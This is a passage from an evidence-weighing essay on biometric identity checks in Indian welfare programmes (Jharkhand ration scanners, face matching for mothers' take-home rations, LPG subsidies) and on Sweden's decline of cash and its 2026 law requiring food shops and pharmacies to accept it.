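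The state might have avoided most of this harm by ignoring the old stocks and counting only from July. The lottery left the early shops with much larger recorded balances than the late ones, so the two groups can be compared. Customers lost 62 rupees where the average balance was 7,715 kg, and 20 rupees where it was 3,346 kg. A straight line through those two points reaches zero loss at about 1,300 kg, which suggests that customers would have lost nothing at a shop that started from zero. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar reach the same conclusion in a fuller calculation using each shop's own balance. They estimate that with a clean start, leakage would still have fallen significantly, though by less than it did, and average benefits would not have fallen.

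That estimate assumes that losses rise steadily with the recorded balance, and that the extra nine months with a scanner mattered only because they made the balance larger. The second assumption could be wrong, because dealers in the early areas also had longer to learn how to cheat the machine. Still, about 15% of shops started with almost no recorded surplus, so the calculation does not extrapolate far beyond the data.

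### Cancelled cards

As the scanners spread, the state was also cancelling ration cards. In March 2017 its most senior civil servant announced that every card without a linked Aadhaar number would become void on 5 April. He said that nearly 300,000 cards had already been declared invalid. According to Drèze and colleagues, the state never told the families that their cards had been cancelled or why, and it has not released the list of cancelled cards.

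In the ten districts of the experiment, the state deleted 144,161 cards between October 2016 and May 2018. This was 6% of all cards, three times the share deleted in the previous two years. The state deleted 36% of unlinked cards and 2% of linked ones.

Muralidharan and colleagues had visited a random sample of cardholders, so they could test the government's claim that the cancelled cards were fake. The state had cancelled 213 of the 3,901 cards in that sample, The Wire reports, and only 26 of them were fake. The other 187, or about 88%, belonged to real households. If the same share held across the ten districts, about 127,000 real households lost their cards.

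Some of these families, though real, may have been too well off to qualify. Drèze and colleagues think few were, since most rural households in Jharkhand are eligible and officials hardly looked at eligibility during the drive. There was also no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of the cards officials would have deleted anyway. Almost 56% of the deleted cards were not linked to Aadhaar, according to SabrangIndia's *90% of cancelled ration cards in Jharkhand genuine finds J-PAL study*, so missing Aadhaar numbers cannot explain every cancellation.

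The deletions account for part of the state's apparent success in linking ration cards. By May 2018 more than 99% of cards had a linked number, up from under 80% two years earlier. That percentage rises when a family links its card, but also when the state cancels the card of a family that hasn't.

Jharkhand has continued to remove names from its ration lists. Devdiscourse's *Massive Clean-Up of Inactive Ration Cards in Jharkhand* reports that officials in one district, East Singhbhum, this time ran a verification drive before removing 50,323 of 164,237 cardholders who had not used their cards for at least six months.

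### The contested deaths

On 28 September 2017, an 11-year-old girl named Santoshi Kumari died in Simdega district. Neighbours and activists said she had been asking for rice before she died and her family had none. The state government blamed malaria, but its food minister confirmed that officials had cancelled the family's ration card because it was not linked to Aadhaar, The Wire reports.

Failed fingerprint checks were also part of other cases, including the death of Etwariya Devi, which the Right to Food Campaign, an advocacy network, investigated. Her family was entitled to 25 kg of grain a month but received none from October to December 2017, according to Governance Now's *Aadhaar disruption claims another life*. In October the scanner failed to authenticate her daughter-in-law's fingerprint. Etwariya Devi's pension also failed to arrive in November and December. The family was already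 so poor that it sometimes ate only one meal a day, of rice and salt.

Khera (2019), in *Aadhaar*, attributes more than twenty deaths in Jharkhand to the loss of rations after Aadhaar failures. The state government at the time never accepted that anyone had died of hunger.

The lost rations are better established than the causes of death. These families were very poor and some of the dead were old or ill, so it is hard to say who would have lived with a few more kilos of grain. The official and activist explanations could also both be true, because malnutrition makes infections such as malaria more dangerous. The experiment cannot settle the question. It found no change in how well the average household ate, but that could be true even if a few families had nothing to eat, and a panel of 3,840 is far too small to detect a rise in such rare deaths. The count of twenty is therefore a serious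 allegation based on individual cases, not an estimate of how many people the policy killed.

### The government's savings

The government argued that false claims were draining money meant for the poor and that Aadhaar identity checks would stop them. In September 2017 Jharkhand listed the cancellation of fake ration cards among its main achievements, and officials often presented the drop in grain deliveries as prevented theft. The national government claimed that verifying and deleting records had saved 241.6 billion rupees in the rural jobs programme alone by December 2019.

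In July 2017, deliveries to the early areas fell by 182 rupees' worth of grain per card. About two-thirds of that, or 120 rupees, was a real saving, because the grain would not have reached cardholders anyway. The other third came out of people's rations. Counting the whole fall as theft prevented would have overstated the true figure by half in July and nearly doubled it over the full four months.

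Reported savings from deleted names face a similar objection, because deleting a name lowers spending whether or not the person was real. Khera argues that officials exaggerated how common duplicate claims were and then credited biometrics with savings that never happened. In the rural jobs programme, a survey of 2,907 workers in eight Jharkhand villages found that 57% of the deleted job cards belonged to real workers who lived in the village, had no other card and were willing to work. Eight villages cannot represent the country, but the result casts doubt on any estimate that treats every deleted card as fraudulent.

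### Pain without gain?

Drèze, Khera and two co-authors called the scanners "pain without gain" in 2017, after surveying 890 randomly chosen households in 32 villages. The larger experiment supported their conclusion about the scanners, which increased exclusion and wasted trips and did not reduce leakage. Neither side disputes these findings, but in 2020 they argued about whether reconciliation had changed the overall conclusion.

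Muralidharan and colleagues credit the scanners with at least part of the fall in leakage. The scanners produced the records that made reconciliation possible, and once reconciliation began, leakage fell along with benefits. Drèze and colleagues reply that the state had only recovered some of what dealers had taken earlier. The study measured leakage month by month, so if a dealer put 1,000 kg in his storeroom in March, it counted as leakage in March. If he handed it out in July, when the state sent him less, it reduced the leakage recorded for July. Recorded leakage would therefore fall for a while even if he planned to steal just as much in future.

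The monthly pattern partly supports this objection. In the areas with eleven months of records, leakage in July was 121 rupees per card below its earlier trend. It then rose by about 51 rupees a month relative to that trend, reaching an estimated 32 rupees above it by October. Beneficiaries were still getting about 23 rupees less than their earlier trend implied.

Muralidharan and colleagues consider July a better guide to the long run than the four-month average because the state followed its own rules most closely that month. In the later months, many dealers had negative stocks on the books, which is impossible and suggests that officials were no longer enforcing the rules. That is a fair reason to distrust the October figures as a forecast. But dealers could also draw most heavily on their old stocks in July, so that month's figures may exaggerate the lasting gain.

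Dealers also expected to earn less. Before reconciliation began, dealers in the early areas thought the bribe needed to obtain a shop licence would fall by 72%. A licence is worth less if its holder can steal less. The lottery makes the comparison between areas fair, but fewer than a third of the dealers answered the question, and the estimate is imprecise. The dealers also formed this expectation before July 2017, so it does not show whether the policy would have worked once they adapted to it.

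Drèze and colleagues also objected that articles and a tweet announcing the study reported the fall in leakage without mentioning that the policy had collapsed within four months. They said the publicity gave the impression that this result came from the randomised trial. Muralidharan and colleagues denied any intention to mislead but agreed that they should have separated the trial evidence from the other evidence. They added that they had reported the exclusion prominently throughout, and that other readers had accused them of dwelling too much on early problems.

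In a closing comment in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi (2020) wrote that the missing randomisation was never their main concern. They wanted evidence of a sustained reduction, not a fall that lasted a few weeks. They also doubted that a better-designed version was likely, since the government being advised to give beneficiaries more attention was the same one that had ignored them.

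Both sides agree that reconciliation needs reliable sales records but does not require live fingerprint checks over the internet. Drèze and colleagues would use smartcards instead. Muralidharan and colleagues think the technology matters less than the aim, and contrast Jharkhand, which sought savings, with Andhra Pradesh, which gave leeway to people who could not use its smartcards. They think live checks could also let migrants collect rations at any shop in the country and let people choose between grain and its value in cash. Drèze and colleagues expect similar problems with both uses, and fear that opening every shop to everyone could cause the same chaos on a larger scale.

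On the evidence from 2016 to 2018, Drèze and colleagues are right that the reforms were not shown to produce any lasting gain. Muralidharan and colleagues make a good case that much of the harm came from avoidable decisions, especially the lack of a manual override and the attempt to reclaim eleven months of grain at once. The second attempt at reconciliation, which began in August 2018, would have been the best test of their more hopeful view, but their surveys had ended in November 2017.

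## Face matching for mothers' food rations in India, 2025–2026

In July 2025, India made face matching compulsory in another food programme, for pregnant women, nursing mothers and small children. The food comes from about 1.4 million local centres called Anganwadis, where women from the area earn a modest honorarium for teaching preschool, monitoring children's growth and handing out food. Children aged three to six eat a cooked meal at the centre. Children aged six months to three years, pregnant women, nursing mothers and, in some districts, adolescent girls get a take-home ration of fortified foods, such as blended flours or *panjiri*, a mix of wheat, ghee and dried fruit. The National Food Security Act of 2013 gives pregnant women, nursing mothers and children under six a legal right to this food.

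Workers keep their records in Poshan Tracker, a phone app that the Ministry of Women and Child Development launched in March 2021. The ministry first tried face matching in the app in August 2024, in five states and the city of Chandigarh, and made it an optional step nationwide that December. According to Down To Earth's *Mandatory facial recognition for women's nutrition scheme sparks fears of exclusion*, an order of 30 May 2025 made the step compulsory from 1 July, and the ministry removed the option to skip it.

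### From Aadhaar number to food packet

A woman has to enrol once and then pass a face check when she collects food. 5 Dariya News' *Annapurna Devi chairs meeting of the Parliamentary Consultative Committee* (2025) gives the ministry's description of the steps. To enrol her, the worker verifies her Aadhaar details with a one-time password texted to the phone number on her Aadhaar record. The worker then takes a live photograph, which the system stores if it matches her Aadhaar photo. From the following month, the worker photographs her again and the app compares the new photo with the stored one, offline if necessary.

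An outdated Aadhaar photo should cause trouble mainly at enrolment, because later checks use a more recent picture. However, a woman who enrolled early in pregnancy may look different by the time she is nursing.

Aadhaar does not record biometrics for children under five, so a parent or guardian, usually the mother, must pass the face check for the child. If her face match fails, the child can lose food too. Since August 2025, new registrations have also required a face check.

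### Templates, scores and thresholds

Face-matching software first finds the face in a picture. A neural network then converts the face into a template, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Engineers train the network on many pictures of each person, so that pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The software compares two templates to get a similarity score, and accepts the match if the score reaches a threshold that someone chose.

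Two pictures of the same woman never produce identical templates. Poor light, a different angle, weight gain or eight years of ageing can lower her score, while her sister may score quite high against her picture. Because the right woman's scores overlap with other people's, any threshold will produce some false rejections (the right woman fails) and some false acceptances (the wrong person passes).

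Suppose people make 1,000,000 attempts to collect food, 990,000 of them by the right woman and 10,000 by someone else. With invented error rates, three thresholds might work out like this:

| Threshold | Right women rejected | Other people accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 9,900 (1%) | 500 (5%) |
| 0.6 | 29,700 (3%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| 0.7 | 79,200 (8%) | 5 (0.05%) |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 stops 450 more impostors but rejects 19,800 more entitled women, or 44 for each impostor. Raising it again to 0.7 stops only 45 more impostors and rejects another 49,500 entitled women, or 1,100 for each impostor. Fewer women would be rejected per impostor stopped if impostors were more common, so nobody can choose a sensible threshold without some idea of how many there are.

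The ministry has not published the information needed to judge its choice of face matching. *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* (Rizwan, 2026), an investigation for the Indian news site Decode, reports that the ministry has not disclosed whether anyone tested the system on pregnant women before the launch, or how many false claims it has stopped. The matching software is also unknown. A researcher who examined the app for Decode found Google's ML Kit in it, but Google said ML Kit detects faces and cannot identify people. *India's Facial Recognition Drive On Hungry Children Is Erasing Them* (Pulitzer Center, 2026), Decode's second investigation, says the app passes the detected faces to an undisclosed system for matching.

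### Where women get stuck

The password causes problems before face matching begins. A worker in Delhi told Down To Earth that the woman who needed the ration usually didn't have the phone with her. Husbands were at work and couldn't take calls, and many people were wary of reading out a password because of scams. In the worker's area, 25 people had such problems, some because they had lost the registered number.

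A 26-year-old mother in Jharkhand, whom Rizwan calls Renu, had trouble with both the photograph and the phone. Her Aadhaar photograph was taken when she was 18, and her husband had the linked phone in Delhi, where he worked on a construction site. Ten weeks after she gave birth, her rations stopped and her name came off the list. Preeti was nine months pregnant and anaemic when Rizwan met her in Bihar. She had gone without the ration for four months because her face did not match a photo taken before her marriage. She had twice travelled four kilometres to update it, and both times officials told her the server was down.

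Pregnancy can change a woman's face. *When A Face Scan Decides Who Eats And Who Keeps Their Job* (Rizwan, 2025) cites a gynaecologist who said that changes in skin pigmentation, weight and hair are common and sometimes last after the birth. It also describes a woman in Delhi, eight months pregnant, whose face was matched on her third consecutive day of trying, after the worker asked her to pull her scarf over her head as in the stored picture.

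Some children cannot be enrolled because they lack documents. A four-year-old in Jharkhand could not be enrolled through her mother, whose face no longer matched. She could not get her own Aadhaar number either, because the government did not recognise the birth certificate from the private hospital where she was born. The programme's 2022 rules do not require children to have Aadhaar, according to the Pulitzer Center article.

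Many workers also lack a suitable phone. In a book extract published by Scroll.in, Ramani Atkuri describes visiting Anganwadi workers in villages inside a central Indian tiger reserve in August 2025. None could show her the official phone. Two said theirs had stopped working. Others used a relative's phone because the official one had too little storage. The pilot had similar trouble with phones that had only 2–3 GB of memory, though the government says it has since optimised the app.

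Decode also surveyed 163 workers. Three-quarters reported frequent network failures during face checks, and two-thirds said the system made their work harder. An attempt took more than three minutes. These answers suggest that the problems extend well beyond a few villages, but they only cover the workers' difficulties, so we can't tell from them how many women went home without food.

### Pressure to delete names

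Workers told Rizwan that supervisors wanted the dashboard to show "100% FRS [face recognition system] completion". They said supervisors often told them to remove at least three or four women per centre who kept failing the match, and to add others who could pass. As with Jharkhand's cancelled ration cards, deletions improve the figures. If 46 of a centre's 50 women match, deleting the other four raises the rate from 92% to 100%.

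One supervisor also warned in a message that future deliveries would depend on how many people had passed the face check. A worker who feeds someone the app has rejected would then have to take the food from someone else's share. Shyamla Devi, who runs a centre in Jharkhand, already stretches food for 30 enrolled children to feed the 42 who come.

In some Jharkhand centres, women had to come for scans even though no food had arrived for two months. Devi said the system removed those who stayed away. The programme's rules do not explicitly require women to be scanned periodically to stay eligible.

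The interviews are good evidence that some women lost food because of these failures. Several workers in different states describe the same obstacles, and their accounts of deletions fit the messages they shared. But the interviews are poor evidence of how common the failures are, because reporters did not choose the centres at random. At one centre in Bihar, eight women had lost their places. Rizwan calculates that more than a million would be affected if one centre in ten had similar failures, but nothing in the interviews supports the figure of one in ten.

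Mothers also sometimes receive their rations even when the scan fails. After three failed attempts at a new mother's home, one Delhi worker gave her the food and made a manual entry, hoping her supervisor would understand.

### What the 52.7% counts

The most widely quoted figure comes from the ministry's year-end review, which World Trade Scanner's *Year End Review 2025* reproduces. According to the review, about 47.3 million people were eligible for the take-home ration. Of these, 45.1 million (91.38%) had completed the Aadhaar check and face matching by 31 December 2025, and 27.9 million (52.68%) received a ration using face recognition in December.

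The figure does not show that nearly half had been "locked out", as Rizwan concludes, because it covers only one month and counts only rations that workers handed out through the face check. The rest could include women who failed the check, did not come that month, found no food at their centre, or got their food without a scan.

The percentages also do not match the counts. Dividing 27.9 million by 47.3 million gives 59%, not 52.68%, and 45.1 million is 95% of the total, not 91.38%. The ministry may have used other totals, but no single total gives both percentages. Probably between 53% and 59% of eligible people got a ration through face matching that month.

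About 19.4 million people did not get a December ration through the face check, but only 2.2 million of them had not completed enrolment. The other 17.2 million had already passed the Aadhaar and password steps at least once, so absent husbands and old Aadhaar photos cannot explain most of the gap. Failed monthly matches, missing supplies, missed visits and rations handed out without a scan are all possible causes, and the ministry has not said how much each contributed.

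The ministry told parliament that workers could still give out food without a scan, according to Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Records 89 Per Cent Take-Home Ration Beneficiary Verification Under FRS*. That conflicts with the reported removal of the skip option in July 2025 and with accounts from workers who said they no longer had any flexibility. If the ministry is right, many of the 19.4 million may have received their food as usual.

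### Who is in the denominator

The 47.3 million people eligible for the take-home ration are women, girls and children, although Madhukalya's *2.79 crore anganwadi kids avail benefits of Take-Home Ration scheme* described them all as children. The whole nutrition programme served 86.9 million people by the end of November 2025. The age limits for the ration may also vary between states. Uttar Pradesh gives it to children up to six, according to The Week's *OTP face recognition for take-home ration to be rolled out across UP* (2025). The number of beneficiaries also differs from the number of faces to check, because a pregnant woman who collects food for herself and a two-year-old would count as two beneficiaries, but only her face would be checked.

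A separate government dashboard for September 2025 shows that fewer than half of the 95 million people eligible for supplementary food received it for more than 21 days that month, Scroll.in reports. The total includes children who eat cooked meals at the centres, so it covers much more than the face check. The dashboard also recorded 5 million people as having "opted out", without showing whether they had refused the food or failed to register.

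The ministry's later figures are much higher because they count completed enrolment and matching rather than rations handed out. Kashmir Life's *98.30 Per Cent e-KYC, Face Matching Achieved in Jammu Kashmir* reports that the share rose from 70.82% in July 2025 to 97.87% in June 2026. These figures continue the series that stood at 91% in December, so they are not comparable with the 53% figure for delivery through the face check.

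| Month | Eligible | Enrolled and matched | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | 47.7 million | 44.4 million | 93.2% |
| February 2026 | 47.8 million | 46.4 million | 97.0% |
| June 2026 | 43.7 million "active" | 42.8 million | 97.9% |

Up to February, the percentage rose because about 2 million more people had enrolled while the total barely changed. Between February and June, it rose even though the number of matched people fell by about 3.6 million, because the total fell by even more. The June total covers only "active" beneficiaries. People leave the programme as children grow up and mothers stop nursing, but others join, so ordinary turnover would not obviously shrink the total by 4 million in four months. The ministry may have changed its definition, or stopped counting people who no longer came. Deletions of women who failed the scan could be part of the drop, but most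 of the net fall was among people who had matched at least once.

None of these totals includes women who were never able to register.

In June 2026, 932,322 active beneficiaries remained unmatched. According to South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026), the share matched ranged from 75% in the mountainous northeastern state of Arunachal Pradesh to 99.94% in Karnataka. Two members of parliament asked how many people had received their food late or not at all because of the app, the face check or the password. The ministry replied with the share matched and a list of its support measures, but gave no count of people denied food, so it is unclear how many of the 932,322, if any, went without.

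### The ministry's case

The ministry says the check removes duplicate and fictitious names and ensures that food reaches the registered person. Such fraud is plausible in a programme of this size, but Reetika Khera told Rizwan that there is no rigorous evidence of how much food is diverted. A face check, like the fingerprint scanners, cannot stop a worker from handing over too little food.

Annapurna Devi, the minister, rejected the charge that technology excludes poor women. In The Week's *'Lies misinformation' WCD minister slams Congress for criticising use of tech* (2025), she points out that the number of new beneficiaries of a cash maternity benefit rose from 7.2 million in 2019–20 to 8.0 million in 2024–25. But that benefit began to require face checks only in May 2025, after the period she cites, so the increase does not measure the effect of those checks.

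The ministry's answers to specific problems are more persuasive:

| Measure | Problem it addresses | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline face matching | Poor internet at the centre | Old pictures and changed faces |
| One password for the whole time in the programme | Husbands absent each month | Women who cannot get the first password |
| A nominee can collect the ration | Women who cannot travel | Women who have not managed to register |
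| Helpline in 17 languages | Faults in the app and complaints | Women who do not know it exists |

The single password should greatly help women whose husbands work away, because they need the phone only once. The worker in Delhi told Down To Earth that she had to repeat the process at every distribution, but another there told Rizwan the same month that a woman who had completed her Aadhaar check did not need a new password. Practice may have varied during the first weeks.

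The nominee rule helps a woman who is on bed rest or just home from hospital. It still requires an identity check, since the nominee can collect the food only "after e-KYC verification", according to Outlook India's *17,990 Jan Aushadhi Stores, 2 Lakh Anganwadis Upgraded*.

By December 2025 the helpline had received 140,862 complaints and resolved 104,662 of them, or 74%. The helpline also serves two other schemes, and the Ministry of Women and Child Development does not separate workers' complaints from beneficiaries'. *Digital Technologies in ICDS Scheme* (2025), the ministry's reply to parliament, describes the helpline as a way for workers to register grievances. Preeti and other women who had lost their rations had never heard of it. Parliament had asked whether people without phones or internet could get the full service, but the ministry answered that there are "no entry barriers"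 to registration.

### Other documents, from February 2026

In December 2025 nearly 10,000 Anganwadi workers protested in Karnataka, and ten of them met ministry officials in Delhi, who promised to allow alternatives to Aadhaar. Rizwan reports that an app update on 11 February 2026 partly fulfilled that promise. Workers can now upload a voter card, bank passbook, passport or ration card for a pregnant or nursing woman, and she joins the list once a supervisor approves the document.

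This gives a woman with a lost phone number or an outdated Aadhaar photo a way to register. But it depends on the supervisor, who may also be under pressure to show a high matching rate. Registration through a father's or guardian's Aadhaar still requires a face capture, and Rizwan writes that the workaround as a whole leaves face recognition in place. Preeti had a healthy baby in December, but her name was still missing from the list in March.

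### Cooking gas and voter cards

In September 2026 the government announced a similar condition for a much larger group. From 1 October, households would need to complete a biometric Aadhaar check to buy cooking gas at the subsidised price, according to Prokerala's *Aadhaar authentication mandatory for subsidised LPG refills from Oct 1* (2026). The check is meant to remove duplicate connections and stop businesses from using household cylinders. Customers need to pass only once, at a showroom, through an app or with the person who delivers the cylinder. Those who decline can still buy gas at the market price.

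Moneycontrol Hindi's *LPG Subsidy* (2026) reports that 89.9% of 274.3 million household customers had completed the check by 19 September. About 27.7 million had not, with less than two weeks left. Some of those connections were presumably the duplicates the government wanted to find, but poor families with genuine connections may be unable to afford the market price.

Rajiv Ranjan Singh, the minister for village government, has reportedly proposed requiring a voter card number as well as a biometric check for payments under his ministry's schemes. The card would replace Aadhaar as the means of identifying beneficiaries. The New Indian Express' *Civil society group urges Centre to delink welfare benefits from voter roll* (2026) reports that a group of former officials and others wrote to him on 12 November to object. They asked for a public assurance that no eligible person would lose benefits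 because they were missing from the electoral roll or failed a biometric check. Poshan Tracker has accepted a voter card in place of Aadhaar since February, but Singh's plan would make the card compulsory for his ministry's payments. Someone could then lose a welfare payment, as well as their vote, because of a mistake on the electoral roll.

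## Sweden's decline of cash

Shops, banks and customers in Sweden gave up cash gradually, mostly because they found cards and phones more convenient. Sweden never withdrew its cash, unlike India, which withdrew most of its banknotes in 2016. The share of people in central bank surveys who had paid cash for their latest purchase in a shop fell from about 40% in 2010 to 5% by September 2025. People can still buy food with notes almost anywhere, but those without a bank account may find it very hard to pay the rent or an electricity bill. For those bills, the transition to digital payment has been forced, even though no government ordered it.

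### How shops and banks gave up cash

Notes and coins are legal tender in Sweden, which in principle obliges everyone to accept them. But a buyer and a seller can agree on another form of payment, according to the government's bill on cash, *Åtgärder för att stärka kontanternas funktionssätt* (2026). In practice, a "cards only" sign at the door is usually enough to establish such an agreement.

Cards replaced most cash in shops. For payments between private individuals, the main replacement was Swish, a phone app launched by the large banks in 2012 that moves money between bank accounts within seconds. In 2025, 91% of people had used Swish in the past month, though only 2% had used it for their latest purchase in a shop.

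Swish users confirm payments with BankID, an electronic identity that banks issue to their customers. People also use BankID to sign contracts and to log in to most public services, including the tax agency and the health service. People whom banks refuse as customers can therefore have trouble dealing with the state as well as with shops.

As fewer customers pay in cash, each cash payment costs the shop more to handle. Suppose a shop makes 10,000 sales a month and spends 3,000 kronor on having its takings collected, buying change and counting the till, however many customers use cash:

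| Share of sales in cash | Cash sales | Cost per cash sale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 4,000 | 0.75 kronor |
| 10% | 1,000 | 3 kronor |
| 5% | 500 | 6 kronor |

These figures are invented, and in practice some costs fall when there is less cash to count. But at some point the shop may decide that serving its last few cash customers is not worth the trouble. Its customers then have less reason to carry notes, so the shop next door also takes less cash and the nearest cash machine gets less use. The machine's owner then has to decide whether it is still worth running.

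Surveys cited by the government support parts of this account. Nearly a third of people in 2023 said they had cut back on cash, mainly because few places accepted it and because digital payment was easy. Businesses that still took cash said they did so mainly because customers wanted it. Those that had stopped cited mainly the risk of robbery, followed by the time spent handling cash and the difficulty of depositing it. Depositing cash had become harder because the number of bank counters where businesses could do so fell by about 85% between 2017 and 2024. One company, Loomis, handles almost all cash collection from shops.

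The decline has been uneven. In April 2026 the trade association Svensk Handel surveyed 300 shops, half of them grocers. Zabielski (2026), in *Är kontantdöden nära?*, reports that 95% of the grocers took cash, the same share as in 2020, while the share among other shops had fallen from 88% to 75%. Overall, 78% of shops did not expect ever to stop taking cash. About a decade ago, by contrast, two-thirds of retailers told researchers that they would stop by 2030, according to Dagens PS's *Trots ny lag* (2026).

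### The central bank's survey

The best figures on how people pay come from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. In the latest round of its survey, 2,008 randomly selected people aged 18 to 84 responded between 8 and 19 September 2025. The bank weighted the answers by gender, age and region to match the population.

The Riksbank's *Payment habits in Sweden* (2026) reports that the share of respondents who had paid cash for their latest shop purchase fell from 10% to 5% in two years. The share who ever withdrew cash from a machine fell from 71% to 56%. Both drops are too large to be explained by sampling error. However, many cash machines were out of order that summer, so part of the decline may have been temporary.

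These figures don't measure how many people have trouble paying. Some people who paid by card would have preferred cash, and about one in three who had wanted to pay cash in a shop had been refused. Some of those who paid cash could easily have used a card. Seven in ten said they could manage without cash, but the rest are not all digitally excluded, because those who said they needed cash wanted it for technical failures, a crisis or war.

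A better clue is that 98% of respondents had used some kind of card in the past month. The other 2% would be about 160,000 of Sweden's roughly 8 million adults in the surveyed age range. Some of them may not have needed a card that month, but the survey left out everyone over 84 and, as a general survey, probably reached few recent arrivals or people in unstable housing.

Older people and people outside the big cities were more likely than others to dislike the decline of cash. About 60% of those over 65 had bought something online in the past month, compared with 80–89% of younger people. Both findings suggest that more older people struggle, although someone can dislike the change and still be able to pay. The Riksbank also names disabled people, newcomers and people without an account as groups at risk, but does not estimate how many of them cannot make the payments they need to.

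### Paying a bill without a bank account

By early 2026, Sweden had only 32 places where people could pay a bill over the counter, in cash or by card, without being a customer of a particular bank. Riksbank's *Important to be able to pay with simple payment methods* (2026) puts the decline at 95% since 2017 and 80% since 2021, which implies about 640 places in 2017 and 160 in 2021. Most of the remaining places are in the south and centre. The fee can reach 200 kronor (about €18) per bill, so someone with three bills a month might pay 600 kronor in fees.

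Another 190 branches of local savings banks offer the service only to their own customers. Some banks also let customers send payment instructions by post, which costs more than paying online and still requires an account.

Anyone legally resident in Sweden or another European Economic Area country has a right to a bank account with basic functions, and the bank must decide within ten business days of a complete application. But a bank can refuse or close an account if opening or keeping it would break money-laundering rules, for example because the bank cannot establish who the customer is or where the money comes from. A customer who appeals to the national consumer disputes board typically waits about six months for a decision. The bank may have to give only two months' notice before closing the account, so the customer could spend about four months without one even if the appeal succeeds.

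The right to an account also does not include BankID or Swish. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026) lists new arrivals, people with intellectual disabilities and people without a Swedish bank account among those who lack BankID or have difficulty getting it. The government has asked the police to create a state-issued alternative, which could help all three groups. The Riksbank wants it to work on a phone so that people can pay with it, but people without smartphones would still need another option. They already have trouble paying for parking and public transport where an app is required.

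Relatives can help, but someone with a power of attorney often has to take the original document to a branch before the bank will let them act for another person. In December 2025 the government proposed a national register of representatives, which would let banks check such authority more easily.

Danes who cannot use their country's compulsory digital mail can apply for an exemption. Swedes who cannot pay digitally have no exemption to apply for, because no rule requires them to pay that way. They have trouble paying because other people have stopped offering alternatives.

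We know much more about the loss of places to pay in Sweden than about the harm it did. Researchers do not appear to have estimated how many people missed a rent payment, fell into debt or went without something because a counter closed or a shop refused cash. Sweden has no equivalent of the Jharkhand experiment or the district comparisons used to study India's banknote withdrawal. The harm would be hard to estimate because cash declined slowly across the whole country while incomes, phones and banking habits also changed. Still, counters closed at different times in different places, so a difference-in-differences study of late payments or debt-collection cases might be possible.

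### What most people gained

The Riksbank concludes that digital payment has made paying faster and easier for the great majority of people. This is plausible, because most people chose Swish and cards while shops still took cash, and have used them more and more since. People can repay a friend on the spot without finding a cash machine, and shops that take no cash have less for robbers to steal. Reported shop robberies have almost halved and bank robberies have become very rare, though the disappearance of cash is only one likely reason.

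People who have adapted may still want others to be able to use cash, or want to keep it as a backup themselves. Almost half of the Riksbank's respondents thought the decline of cash was a bad thing. In a 2024 survey for Bankomat, the bank-owned company that runs many of the country's cash machines, 83% wanted cash to remain an option and only 11% wanted a society without it. (Bankomat has a business interest in the question, but the Riksbank's results point the same way.)

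Most Swedes gave up cash voluntarily, so their gains are much easier to believe than those the Indian government claimed for its identity checks. But small conveniences for millions of people don't show what it costs someone without a bank account to pay the rent, and an average would hide that cost.

### The banks' duty to provide cash

Since January 2021, the law has required Sweden's six largest banks to make sure people can withdraw cash throughout the country. No more than 0.3% of the population may live over 25 km by road from the nearest withdrawal point. A similar rule covers places where businesses can deposit their takings. The banks can share the work, and Bankomat does much of it for them.

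The rule has worked as measured by distance. The share of people living too far from a withdrawal point fell from 0.25% in 2023 to 0.21% in spring 2025. But the number of withdrawal points fell by about 20% between 2020 and 2025. Closing one of ten machines in a town hardly changes anyone's distance to the nearest one. The postal and telecom agency, which supervises the banks, says they could remove 838 machines from the three largest cities and still meet the target.

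The weakness of this measure became clear in the summer of 2025, after Bankomat stopped using Loomis to fill its machines and started transporting the cash itself. Between May and September, up to 30% of its machines were out of service at times, and some counties had only one or a few in operation. Even so, the supervisor found that the banks were meeting their target for withdrawals.

They could do so largely because the target also counts the tills of ICA, a supermarket chain. Riksbank's *Continued challenges for cash* (2026) reports that ICA shops were almost 41% of all withdrawal points in December 2025. But only ICA Banken and Swedbank customers can withdraw money there, and only when the shop thinks it has enough in the till. For everyone else, the nearest official withdrawal point may be one they cannot use. The Riksbank wants stricter rules on which places count, including a requirement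 that a bank has a contract with whoever runs them.

Businesses had less protection. In July 2025 the supervisor concluded that there were too few places to deposit takings and referred the matter to the financial regulator, which closed the case because the shortage had already ended. The official deposit points include machines that accept no coins and, according to the Riksbank, take only about 500–1,000 kronor a day. Such machines are of little use to a busy shop, and a shop that cannot deposit its cash has another reason to stop accepting it.

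### The 2026 cash law

On 1 July 2026 a new law began requiring food shops and pharmacies to accept cash at staffed tills. The law, *Lag om skyldighet för livsmedelsbutiker och apotek att ta emot kontant betalning* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), limits the duty to 25 coins and a tenth of the "price base amount", an official figure that follows inflation. In 2026 that tenth is 5,920 kronor (about €540), more than enough for a week's groceries.

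The exceptions are broad. A shop can refuse cash if accepting it would make the premises unsafe or cost too much for the shop to stay open. It can also refuse a single payment for any acceptable reason, such as a full till or suspected money laundering. Shops with only self-service tills are exempt, so a grocer could avoid the duty by removing its staffed ones. The law also does not cover petrol stations, kiosks, restaurants or any other retailers.

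No authority enforces the law. Shops decide for themselves whether an exception applies and face no penalty if they are wrong, and customers gain no right to pay in cash that they could enforce in court. The Council on Legislation, a group of senior judges who review bills, called the law unnecessary and ineffective and advised against it. The judges pointed out that acceptance of cash at food shops and pharmacies was already satisfactory. The government's inquiry had found no pharmacy that refused cash.

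The government replied that it wanted to act before acceptance fell, because restoring cash later would cost shops more than keeping it. This reasonably answers the criticism that the law is unnecessary, since a shop that has got rid of its tills and its cash-collection contract will not easily bring them back. It does not answer the criticism that the law is ineffective, because a duty without penalties may not hold grocers back if falling use ever makes cash so costly to handle that they want to stop accepting it.

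### Inclusion and emergencies

The government said the law would help people who cannot pay digitally and let Swedes buy necessities if a cyberattack, power cut or war disabled the payment system. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has made the second aim more pressing. Both aims are reasons to keep cash, but they require different measures.

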